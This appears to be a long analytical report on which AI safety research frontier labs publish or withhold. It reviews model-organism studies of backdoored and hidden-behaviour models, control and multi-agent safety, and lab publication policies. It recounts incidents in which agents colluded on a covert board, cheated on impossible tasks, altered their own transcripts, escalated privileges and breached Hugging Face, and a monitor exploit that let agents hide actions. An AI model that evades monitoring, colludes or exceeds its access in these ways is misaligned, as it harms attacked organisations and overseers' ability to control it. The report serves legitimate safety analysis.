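| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold. Method: screening models, January 2025. Measurement: automated attacks on the screens, October 2026 | Threshold. Measurement: retrained open model, August 2025 | Threshold. Card only: Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
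| Cyberattack | No threshold. Measurement: simulated operations, October 2026 | Threshold. Measurement: Astra, September 2026 | Threshold. Measurement: 50 challenges, March 2025 |
| Automated AI research | Threshold. Card only: Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Threshold. Measurement: *PaperBench*, April 2025 | Threshold. Card only: Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold. Measurement of a related harm: Claude conversations, January 2026 | No threshold since April 2025. None in sample | Threshold. Measurement: tests with human participants, announced September 2025 |
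| Misalignment | Threshold. Measurement: risk report, August 2026 | Research Categories. Measurement: case reports, September 2026 | Threshold. Measurement: stealth tests, May 2025 |
| Many systems or institutions interacting | No threshold. None in sample | No threshold. Case reports only, September 2026 | No threshold; in the 2025 agenda but set aside. Method, untested: December 2025 |

### Gaps at one lab and gaps at all three

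Risk from interacting systems is the strongest candidate for a shared gap. No lab has a threshold for it, and the sample contains only one untested proposal and a few accidents. Strictly, it is a publication gap only at Google DeepMind, which includes the subject in its main risk list but explained why it was leaving structural risks to others. OpenAI and Anthropic leave the subject off their main lists.

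All three labs also lean towards measurement. Only two of the 18 cells contain a method, and one of those is the untested proposal. This is partly due to the choice of examples. Labs have published many techniques for training and monitoring models, so a fuller table would have more methods in the misalignment row. The imbalance is harder to explain this way for automated AI research, because the labs have set thresholds for it and a reader would expect work on what to do once a model crosses them.

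Strauss and colleagues found only six papers' worth of work on AI behaviour from five companies up to March 2025, so research on manipulation started from a low base at all five. Google DeepMind then added manipulation to its list of risks and built tests for it. OpenAI removed it from its list, so it has no publication gap there, although removing a risk requires no research. Comparing labs over time therefore requires the earlier versions of their lists.

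Anthropic's cyber work is the reverse case. It is one of the areas in which the company has been most active in 2026, but an outsider who started from its four thresholds would not look for it. Google DeepMind's table entry for weapons is the most likely to change with more searching, because the sample includes only a report on one model for a danger the lab has listed since its framework began.

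### When a risk does not need a paper

A lab's defenders can object that counting papers is the wrong way to judge whether it acts on its priorities. Some risks call for tighter security, blocked requests or new laws, and a lab that works on those has acted on its priorities even if it publishes no papers. The labs' own plans support this objection.

In May 2026, the roadmap that Anthropic keeps alongside its policy listed seven goals: two on security, two on safeguards against misuse, and one each on alignment, internal record-keeping and policy. The company promised to share results publicly for two of them, by reporting its alignment tests in system cards or risk reports and by publishing proposals for policymakers. It didn't promise a paper for any of the seven. OpenAI lists pandemic preparedness, better public policy and tools for cyberdefence among its responses to weapons and cyber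 risks. The nine items on its *Safety* page dated between 7 October and 9 November 2026 also include a tool for stopping AI workloads, a cybersecurity model, protections for teenagers and two updates on particular models. One item, on detecting misalignment, has a title that suggests research. OpenAI posts research elsewhere too, so the page shows what the company calls safety work but not how much research it does.

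The objection is most persuasive for cyberattack. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to its Claude Mythos models to organisations that secure critical software. These partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software up to October. From January 2027, Anthropic also plans to make serious flaws public 30 days after reporting them to the software's maintainers, instead of 90, because another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw (Help Net Security, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, 2026). The shorter deadline puts more pressure on maintainers, and it is debatable whether it makes software safer overall. None of this work would show up in a count of papers, so it would be wrong to infer neglect from a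 low count.

The objection only partly applies to weapons. Blocking requests, vetting users and guarding model weights are product and security work, but showing that the blocks hold is research, as Anthropic acknowledges in describing its red-teaming goal. That evidence matters to outsiders because they cannot test every safeguard themselves. The lack of papers is easier to excuse for nuclear and radiological threats than for biological ones, since OpenAI says its response to nuclear and radiological threats has to take account of rules on classified information.

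Automated AI research needs published safety research, even though it is the risk in the table that seems most likely to need only security and operational work. The only safeguard OpenAI requires at its High threshold is tighter security. Anthropic's plans for its own threshold are mostly security projects, comprehensive logs of AI development and better testing of safeguards. Yet OpenAI explains the High threshold by saying that it must by then have made significant progress on large-scale safety research as well as on operations and security. Anthropic admits that it has struggled to define its threshold and that its judgements about its models are too subjective. These are unsolved research problems that other labs face too, so a published method would also help them.

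Usage rules and investigations only partly excuse the shortage of published research on manipulation. They can deal with people who run persuasion campaigns, but a company can't tell whether its model has become dangerously persuasive without experiments on people. Google DeepMind recognized this when it built tests with human participants. OpenAI's usage rules may be a reasonable response to the harm, but they don't measure how persuasive its models are.

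The labs publish so much on misalignment that they have no gap to justify. For interacting systems, Google DeepMind argues that new norms and institutions should handle structural risks. This is sound when the harm comes from markets, governments or rival companies, but it doesn't cover agents that a single lab trains and runs. No outside institution was in a position to prevent OpenAI's models from passing information to one another through public websites. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the Hugging Face attack and to Astra's abilities as work on monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training.

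## Did the research areas that were nearly empty in 2024 fill up?

Seven of the eleven research areas in the 2024 hand count held three papers or fewer. Delaney and colleagues expected labs to keep neglecting three of them (model organisms of misalignment, multi-agent safety and safety by design) and to do somewhat more work on the other four (control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning). Two years on, model organisms are no longer neglected, but multi-agent safety mostly still is. The shortage of research on groups of agents matters more now than it did in 2024. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately exchanged messages, and hundreds of them attacked another company.

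### How the forecasts worked

Delaney and colleagues did not simply extend their paper counts into the future, because a lab may do research that it never publishes. They asked what a company would gain or lose by working in each area. They considered its reputation with customers and recruits, its ability to comply with present or likely regulation, and the usefulness of its products. Training on human feedback does well on all three, since it makes chatbots less offensive, less likely to produce illegal material and much more helpful. It was also the area with the most papers. In the seven small areas, they found weaker incentives:

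| Research area | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness to products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model organisms | Little to gain, and misaligned models could alarm the public | Evidence of danger could bring new rules or legal liability | Little |
| Multi-agent safety | Weak, because nobody may know whose system caused a failure | Weak, for the same reason | Agents that cooperate well are valuable |
| Safety by design | Little public attention | Lawmakers can't order a scientific breakthrough | Unlikely to improve current systems |
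| Control | Matters mainly to experts, and implies that a company's models may have bad intentions | None known | Could allow a company to use a model that might be misaligned |
| Honesty | Builds trust | Strict rules unlikely soon | High, because false answers limit what customers can do |
| Power-seeking | Small, because most of the danger lies in the future | Indirect, through liability for accidents | Could make products less capable |
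| Unlearning | Could prevent embarrassing leaks of personal data | Helps with European privacy law | Little direct benefit |

Under Stein-Perlman's post about the study, a commenter asked why control was not among the areas expected to stall, given that it had no papers and few incentives. The study's explanation is that control doesn't conflict with a company's interests, so labs would probably adopt it if outsiders showed that it worked. Model organisms, by contrast, could bring a company bad publicity and lawsuits. The forecasts therefore depended at least as much on what might deter a company as on what it might gain.

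Delaney and colleagues called their predictions tentative and gave no numbers or deadlines, so one or two more papers could count as growing "somewhat". Among later counts, Strauss and colleagues had no separate category for control, unlearning or safety by design, and the Future of Life Institute's totals combine all areas, so any test of the forecasts has to rely on individual publications. These can prove that a lab entered a field but not that it stayed out.

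### Model organisms

Delaney and colleagues made one exception in their forecast on model organisms, saying that Anthropic might continue the work against its commercial interests. It did, and OpenAI's researchers also took up the method.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to hide a worrying behaviour. Most of the team worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They started with copies of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B and trained each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as deferring to users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. Some models learned the behaviour from 3,000 sample conversations that displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the behaviour had appeared. The researchers then used one of two methods to train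 each model not to confess, making one model for each combination of behaviour, training data and confession training.

An AI investigator running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about what the model was hiding. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each set of tools, or 896 times per set. With ordinary chat alone, it found the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best extra tool, which used a helper model to write many varied passages for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58 per cent.

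Success rates also varied widely between models. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against models that had learned from documents, but the tool gave little advantage against models that had learned from conversations and then had the stricter training not to confess. Someone auditing a real system would not know how a fault had got into it, so the 58 per cent average is a poor guide to how often a real audit would succeed.

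Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. OpenAI researchers reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) and found that training on bad advice had the same effect. They trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

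Wang and colleagues then compared the model's internal features before and after this training. From 2.1 million features, they picked out the ten that most strongly pushed the model towards or away from misalignment. The most influential, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. For the model trained on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely.

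Delaney and colleagues thought companies might be nervous about such work because its findings could give governments a reason to regulate them. The commenter who asked about control pointed out that if researchers struggled to produce misaligned models, that would suggest alignment is easier and regulation less urgent. OpenAI's findings support both sides. A small amount of bad advice on one subject made the model behave badly on many others, but a few hundred good examples corrected it. Publishing such results doesn't make an obvious case for new laws.

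A strict repeat of the 2024 count might not show much growth in this row. The count gives each paper one label, so OpenAI's study could fall under interpretability and *AuditBench* under safety evaluations. Sheshadri was a fellow, so his paper might not count as Anthropic's under the first-author rule unless the company also posted it on its website. Whatever the labels, researchers at two of the three labs now build misaligned models to study them, which Delaney and colleagues expected commercial incentives to discourage.

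The quality of the models is less certain. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a good model organism must reliably show the planted behaviour and remain about as capable as the original model, because a damaged model is a poor guide to an undamaged one. Six of the studies it compares, published between 2024 and 2026, measured the planted behaviour, but only one of them checked general conversational ability, and only partly. Sheshadri and colleagues did test their models for unintended behaviours and for loss of ability to follow instructions.

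### Multi-agent safety before the Hugging Face incident

Delaney and colleagues thought that multi-agent safety would become more relevant as companies built systems that act on their own, but that the difficulty of assigning blame might still hold research back. If several companies' agents crash a market together, it may be impossible to tell whose agent was responsible. Companies that wanted to test their agents against one another might also run into competition law.

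Google DeepMind has since published proposals on the subject. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warned that AI agents were on course to form a vast, unplanned economy closely tied to the human one. They discussed ways to steer it, such as auctioning scarce resources. In December, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) set out four layers of protection in *Distributional AGI Safety*: rules for the markets in which agents trade, safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole group, and regulation. They argued that the layers would give strong protection if they tended to fail for different reasons.

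They were concerned that a group of agents may be able to do what none of its members can. In their example, an agent that has to write a financial report sends one agent to find company filings, another to extract the figures and a third to analyse them. Testing each agent separately would not reveal that the group can do financial analysis. They therefore suggested tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete.

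They also noted that most existing safety methods, including human feedback and the monitoring of models' written reasoning, assume a single powerful system. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, made a similar observation about other surveys of AI risk.

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced a fund of up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google.org and ARIA, a British government research agency. The fund will support outside researchers who build realistic test environments, study how networks of agents behave, strengthen the systems agents use to identify and trust one another, or find ways to oversee large groups of agents. The company acknowledged that most safety tests still examined models in isolation, and that nobody had the tools to predict or measure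 sudden changes in how groups of agents behave. Delaney and colleagues had said the field would progress slowly without outside funding, and Google DeepMind's contribution suggests that it also thought the field needed the money.

### What happened at Hugging Face

About a month after that announcement, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing them in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the outside world. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, about 1,200 agents that were not supposed to communicate posted more than 70,000 messages on a covert message board. Some had impossible tasks and used the board to look for ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack. In some messages, agents urged others to accept "permadeath" for the good of "the collective", even if that meant failing at their own tasks.

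According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, one agent found Hugging Face login details exposed online and shared them with the group. An agent later used them to break into several of the company's servers. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated, but OpenAI gave them only limited records and six days of access. The message board was not an isolated case, as other researchers later found about 18,000 messages that OpenAI's agents had left on an obscure German wiki, starting in May.

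In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that agents that are safe alone are often not safe in a group. He is research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds work on such problems and so has an interest in this conclusion. He counts the attack as one of three prominent multi-agent incidents within a year. In another, Anthropic's agents coordinated while pressing a volunteer software maintainer to accept malicious code. In the third, hackers split a campaign among several agents to get past a model's safeguards.

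Much of the Hugging Face incident can be explained without considering how agents behave in groups. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress said that researchers had essentially triggered it by setting the agents roughly 200 impossible tasks. A single agent might also cheat at an impossible task, and it could have used the exposed login details. OpenAI promised tighter limits on internet access, more isolated sandboxes, more monitoring of agents' reasoning and a faster response to alerts, but only the isolation deals specifically with agents working together. Still, the message board allowed one agent's discovery to spread to hundreds of others, which testing one agent at a time could not have shown.

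The incident also raises doubts about Google DeepMind's proposals. Tomašev and colleagues begin their market rules with insulation, under which agents should have no direct access to the open internet and people should check their outputs before these affect real systems. OpenAI had enabled neither internet access nor communication between agents, but by its account the agents exploited its research infrastructure to obtain both. Layers of protection that share the same infrastructure may fail together, and Tomašev and colleagues argue for several layers on the assumption that such joint failures are rare.

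All the agents in this attack undisputedly belonged to OpenAI, whereas Delaney and colleagues had assumed that a multi-agent failure would involve several developers, so nobody would know whom to hold responsible. A lab that runs thousands of copies of its own model therefore has a strong reason to study how they behave together, whether or not other companies cooperate. Google DeepMind's fund is mainly about agents from different organisations, but research on detecting dangerous behaviour in groups would also apply to agents from a single lab.

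### Areas that were expected to grow

Labs have published research on control since 2024, and Google DeepMind's 2025 agenda includes control as a second line of defence in case a model is misaligned.

In honesty research, the labs have studied the reasoning that models write before they answer. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for giving bad advice, then read its reasoning. The original model often referred to its role as ChatGPT, while the retrained versions sometimes described themselves as another character, such as a "bad boy". The reasoning therefore gave some warning that the model had changed. Such warnings depend on an intact record, however, and TechCentral.ie reports that agents in the Hugging Face incident found ways to alter or delete their own transcripts.

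Attempts to make a model honest by changing its internal workings have produced less encouraging results. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues described early experiments of this kind as promising. But in *AuditBench*, the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent when it could use a tool that pushed the target model's internal activity towards honest answers. Delaney and colleagues also expected honesty research to grow because customers want accurate products. The work by Wang, Sheshadri and their colleagues is mainly about catching misbehaviour, so the growth has come partly for a different reason.

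Delaney and colleagues predicted that labs would study power-seeking more once models were capable enough to do it in practice. CBS News reported that, in an episode separate from the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents gave themselves greater privileges in software that the company hosted and attacked its internal networks more than once. Outsiders have not assessed this episode because it fell outside the period covered by METR's and Redwood's records. Obtaining unauthorised access is close to what researchers mean by power-seeking, although agents may do it only to finish a task.

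Published research under that name is harder to find. About a tenth of the 44 questions that Wang and colleagues used to test for misalignment were about power, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. But they counted a wish for more power as misaligned only if the answer was also malicious or illegal. Google DeepMind's 2025 tests of whether models could evade oversight are also relevant, but they would probably fall under safety evaluations in the 2024 categories. The condition in the forecast has been met, but it is less clear whether the research has grown.

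Research on unlearning may have grown less than Delaney and colleagues expected when they cited DeepMind's recent papers and a competition in which more than a thousand teams proposed new methods. The field began with European privacy rules that give people a right to have their data erased, but the 2024 count left out papers on erasing personal data, so a lab could keep working on unlearning without adding to the count.

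Labs can also screen requests and answers, as Anthropic does for dangerous biology, an option the incentives analysis did not weigh. They have a commercial reason to prefer this, because unlearning removes specialist knowledge for everyone, while screening lets them keep it in the model and offer it to customers who need it. However, a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the screens but could not easily recover knowledge that had been properly removed.

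### Safety by design

The forecast that safety by design would stay neglected was based on the drawbacks of abandoning deep learning when no well-researched alternative exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an outside organisation that had long been a leading supporter of attempts to define agency and intelligence mathematically, had already moved away from that work because it doubted results would come in time. But ARIA, a government funder, had put £59 million into a programme to build AI systems with formal guarantees of safety.

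In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that formal verification remains of interest but that the complexity of modern agents is a practical obstacle. Verifying a market of agents will be harder than verifying one. The most advanced labs still build their main systems with deep learning, as the forecast assumed, though there may still be smaller research projects on alternatives.

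### What the incentives left out

Delaney and colleagues did consider researchers' convictions. They noted that all three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale AI risks, but left values out of the analysis because they couldn't tell which research areas those values would favour. They also thought companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes rose. They made one exception, for Anthropic on model organisms, which was in effect an allowance for conviction. That exception was correct, but it doesn't explain OpenAI's work.

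Outside research better explains why OpenAI did this work. Betley and colleagues had already shown publicly that OpenAI's model could turn malicious after narrow training. Keeping quiet would no longer have protected the company's reputation, while a study that explained the fault and offered a repair could improve it. The 2024 analysis treats finding a fault as something a company can choose to avoid, but outsiders can find one themselves if they can train the company's model.

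The analysis also included little about cost. Sheshadri and colleagues adapted an existing model, Llama, and another version of Claude wrote the sample conversations. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the training examples for models that misbehave when their instructions suggest that oversight is low. With commercial models doing this work, a small team can produce many such models without much support from company leaders. Because Sheshadri and colleagues used Llama, they also revealed nothing embarrassing about Anthropic's products.

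Delaney and colleagues foresaw that AI would assist more safety research. Claude helped build the *AuditBench* models and investigated them, and OpenAI researchers used o3 to help interpret the features they had found inside GPT-4o.

The Hugging Face incident adds self-protection as a motive, which reputation, regulation and usefulness only partly cover. A lab now runs large numbers of its own agents with access to valuable systems, and those agents can damage the lab. OpenAI would have reason to study groups of agents even if no customer, journalist or regulator ever heard about the attacks on its internal networks. Delaney and colleagues wrote mainly about harm from products that a company sells, at a time when agents were much less capable.

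The table shows how each forecast had turned out by autumn 2026. "Confidence" is how firmly the published evidence supports that judgement, and it is lower where the judgement depends on a lab not having done something.

| Research area | Forecast in 2024 | Outcome | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model organisms | Stay neglected, except perhaps at Anthropic | Failed: Anthropic and OpenAI both published substantial studies | High |
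| Multi-agent safety | Stay neglected, with some work at DeepMind | Mostly held: proposals and a fund for outsiders, but little sign of large experiments | Medium |
| Safety by design | Stay neglected | Probably held: main systems still use deep learning | Low |
| Control | Grow somewhat | Held: labs have published on it | Medium |
| Honesty | Grow somewhat | Held, partly to catch misbehaviour | Medium |
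| Power-seeking | Grow if models began to show it | Related behaviour appeared; growth in research unclear | Low |
| Unlearning | Grow somewhat | Unclear | Low |
| AI-assisted safety research | Grow significantly | Held | High |

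## What safety research do labs leave unpublished, and why?

A lab can study a danger without publishing a paper about it. Outsiders learn of such work mainly from researchers who leave, journalists, and independent assessors whom the companies let in. They have described research that companies delayed, trimmed or blocked. None of them could measure the total, so nobody outside a lab knows what share of its safety research stays private.

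### Tighter rules at Google DeepMind

In April 2025, Heikkilä and Morris reported in the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. They cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent, new data shows* (2026) describes the new rules as a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Three former scientists said the company was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or show its Gemini model to be weaker than rivals, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

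Some of the affected work was safety research. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that the company also blocked some papers revealing vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, to avoid seeming "hostile". Finding such vulnerabilities is a large part of robustness research.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research. The reply is compatible with the complaints, since the embargo covered only some papers and delayed them rather than suppressing them. But even a delay can keep a paper out of a count. A paper finished in January 2025 and held for six months would have come out in July, after the data collected by Strauss and colleagues end, and a blocked paper would never be counted at all.

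In *Career Update*, a first-hand account from the month before the Financial Times report, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He studies how to attack AI models, and was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic after seven years at Google. His publication record would have looked normal to an outsider. Less stubborn colleagues may have given up, which a list of papers can't show. Carlini kept the details of his complaints private, so readers don't know which projects the process held back. He blamed the company's leadership and praised his immediate managers. The safety researchers Finke knew at DeepMind had made similar complaints.

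The number of generative AI papers from Google DeepMind also fell between 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues found no steeper fall at any other institution they tracked, excluding Meta. They suggest that the company may have withheld work for competitive reasons, and that it was also changing from a research lab into the home of the Gemini product. This change could have reduced the number of papers without leaving research unpublished, because scientists who move to product work may stop doing research.

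The fall in publishing is weak evidence of secrecy for two other reasons. It covers all generative AI research, not just safety. Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published noticeably less, though the three universities had no chatbot to protect.

Strict publication rules can also move research from one lab to another. Nolan reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks where AI researchers work. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. A quarter of those who left in the latest year went to Anthropic. Zeki's founder thinks the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive, but staff also mentioned competitors' pay, low morale and the pressure to build products.

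### Disputes at OpenAI

The complaints about OpenAI come from economists as well as safety researchers. In December 2025, Wired reported that the company had become more guarded about research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Wired's four anonymous sources, quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, said this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. Tom Cunningham, who left, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope. Most counts of technical safety research would exclude this work even if OpenAI published it.

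Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, the company suspected them of leaking details of its models' architectures. Balesni had been urging AI companies not to adopt designs that would stop people from reading a model's chain of thought. He said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it.

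OpenAI said it fired the three employees for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and say they never received a written explanation. They warned that the firings were having a chilling effect on former colleagues, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Neither side describes OpenAI blocking a safety paper. But researchers also share unpublished ideas in conversation, and they will do so less if they fear for their jobs.

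OpenAI's research leaders responded to the safety argument in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They agreed that the industry should commit to keeping models monitorable, and pointed to their published research on the subject, a set of tests they had released for others to use, the system card for the GPT-6 Astra model and several blog posts. This public record is substantial, but the dispute was partly about designs that OpenAI keeps secret. In September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but made less of its reasoning visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". Outsiders can study OpenAI's general methods for monitoring reasoning, but they would need to know more about Astra's design to settle that disagreement.

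### What other labs keep private

Carlini thought Anthropic's approach to publishing matched his own. As he understood it, the company did not publish its work on training better models and designing products, but published safety research because safety should not be a competitive advantage. He based this view on more than twenty hours of conversations before he joined, and acknowledged that he had received assurances other recruits might not get.

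Anthropic still limits what its safety staff can share in order to protect commercial secrets. In October 2026, the company agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems. It told employees they could share information with METR's staff, except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak.

Meta also has relevant unpublished information. It took part, with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might go rogue. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) draws on non-public information from all four. xAI is harder to assess because it has no papers on the Future of Life Institute's list and did not reply to the institute's 2026 survey.

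### Why a lab might not publish

Commercial secrecy is the best-documented reason labs withhold safety research, and Google DeepMind's embargo is the clearest example. Secrecy most affects research that also improves a model or reveals how a lab built it. Research on training with human feedback can do both, as can research on whether people will be able to monitor a new architecture. The monitoring research may be the most urgent to share, because a lab could commit to a design before outsiders know that it is hard to monitor.

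Commercial secrecy can also restrict an investigation. When METR examined the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak, whom OpenAI had assigned to work with METR, said he had warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access.

Labs also have reason to withhold information that would help attackers. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability research relatively safe to publish, but think labs should keep some robustness research private so that adversaries don't learn how to defeat safeguards. They add that foreign governments can also read whatever labs publish.

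In a recent example, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Publishing the exploit before OpenAI had fixed it would have been reckless. Future models might also learn the exploit from a public account, since developers train them on internet text.

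Counts of published papers are therefore likely to miss a lot of work on robustness, cyberattack and biological weapons. A thorough paper on a biology safeguard would describe the requests that got past it, which is the part an attacker most wants. A lab can keep such details secret and still publish its methods, as Anthropic did when it explained how its screening models work. This kind of secrecy should hide much less interpretability research, although the 2024 hand count missed some because of its search rules. Even in interpretability, some results may reach only a lab's own staff. In November 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire agreed to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the main audience would be its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

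Legal liability matters most for research on products already in use. Strauss and colleagues partly blame commercial motives for the shortage of such research, and call companies' secrecy about their usage records an "economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure". They cite lawsuits against Character.ai, a chatbot company, over bots that allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers in romantic relationships with them. A company that studied the same danger in its own product might produce evidence for people suing it. This argument rests on incentives, so it is weaker evidence than a researcher's account of a blocked paper. If it is right, counts of published papers would most often miss research on emotional dependence, sycophancy and privacy.

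Concern for reputation can affect any result that makes a company look bad. It could explain DeepMind's reported reluctance to publish unflattering comparisons, as could commercial secrecy. Labs with this concern are likely to withhold tests of their own products, comparisons with competitors and studies of AI's wider effects on society. They may also change what a paper says. Carlini wanted scientists to write papers without the "puff" of a press release or the hedging of a legal brief. If a company's reviewers soften a paper's conclusion, counting publications won't detect the change.

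The simplest reason is the effort of writing. Delaney and colleagues mention that companies may not want to go through the process of producing a paper. Carlini notes that some people at every AI company build known good practice into the product, and he doesn't think they should all be publishing. Safeguard engineering, small tests and experiments that found nothing are the least likely to be written up. Anthropic and OpenAI have reduced the effort by running blogs for work too minor for a paper, so less of their research goes unpublished for this reason than before.

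### Safety findings outside papers

A finding that doesn't appear in a paper may still be public in a system card. In the Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of AI companies, OpenAI said it reported outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", and cited the card for its o3 model. That wording lets OpenAI decide which findings to include. A card can also contain useful detail about research methods. In the card for its 2025 open-weight model, OpenAI explained which of its outside reviewers' recommendations it had adopted, and why.

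What a lab releases with such a finding determines whether anyone can check it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. A university researcher could read the evaluation but could not repeat all of it without the same access. OpenAI has also released monitorability tests, which researchers elsewhere can run on their own models. That makes the tests more useful to them than a system card that gives only a score for one model, which the lab may replace within months.

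Incident reports help other companies look for the same abuse in their own records, even though nobody can rerun the events as an experiment. In 2025, Anthropic described how people had used Claude for recruitment fraud, malware, collecting stolen login details and running networks of political bots. Strauss and colleagues criticize Anthropic for not matching such findings with enough research on safeguards for products in use. The METR and Redwood report on the Hugging Face attack also showed other labs what hundreds of cooperating agents might do, though the investigators called their inquiry brief.

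METR and Redwood's later review of OpenAI's monitoring system is less useful to outsiders. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A rival lab with a similar monitor would need more detail to check for the same flaws.

OpenAI negotiated different terms with its outside assessors on different occasions. The company says it publishes the assessors' confidentiality rules, and the assessors often explain the rules as well. The table compares four sets of terms and gives the date the assessors published or announced each one.

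| Assessment of OpenAI | What the company controlled | What readers can learn about omissions |
|---|---|---|
| METR (2025), review of tests on the open-weight model, October 2025 | OpenAI reviewed the text and asked METR to remove a comparison with an unpublished draft | METR explained the removal and said its conclusions had not changed |
| METR, evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post | METR disclosed that it needed approval |
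| METR and Redwood, review of agent monitoring, October 2026, reported by The Straits Times | OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the public summary | The assessors could not independently disclose the redactions |
| Apollo Research, agreed in November 2026, quoted by Mowshowitz | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

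### Should labs publish more?

Carlini argues for openness because researchers still don't know how to make AI systems secure, and no single organisation will work it out alone. If a safety method is kept private, others must rediscover it or go without. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. After the Financial Times report, Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, similarly argued that researchers in many industries would have less access to DeepMind's work. Her example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which shows the value of open science but has little to do with AI safety.

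A 2025 paper on monitoring models' chains of thought argued that developers should preserve the ability to read a model's reasoning. Balesni and Korbak led the paper before they joined OpenAI, and their co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Competition could erode that ability, because a company that gives it up for a more powerful design could push others to follow. All the labs would need to keep a norm of preserving it, so one lab can't establish that norm through private research.

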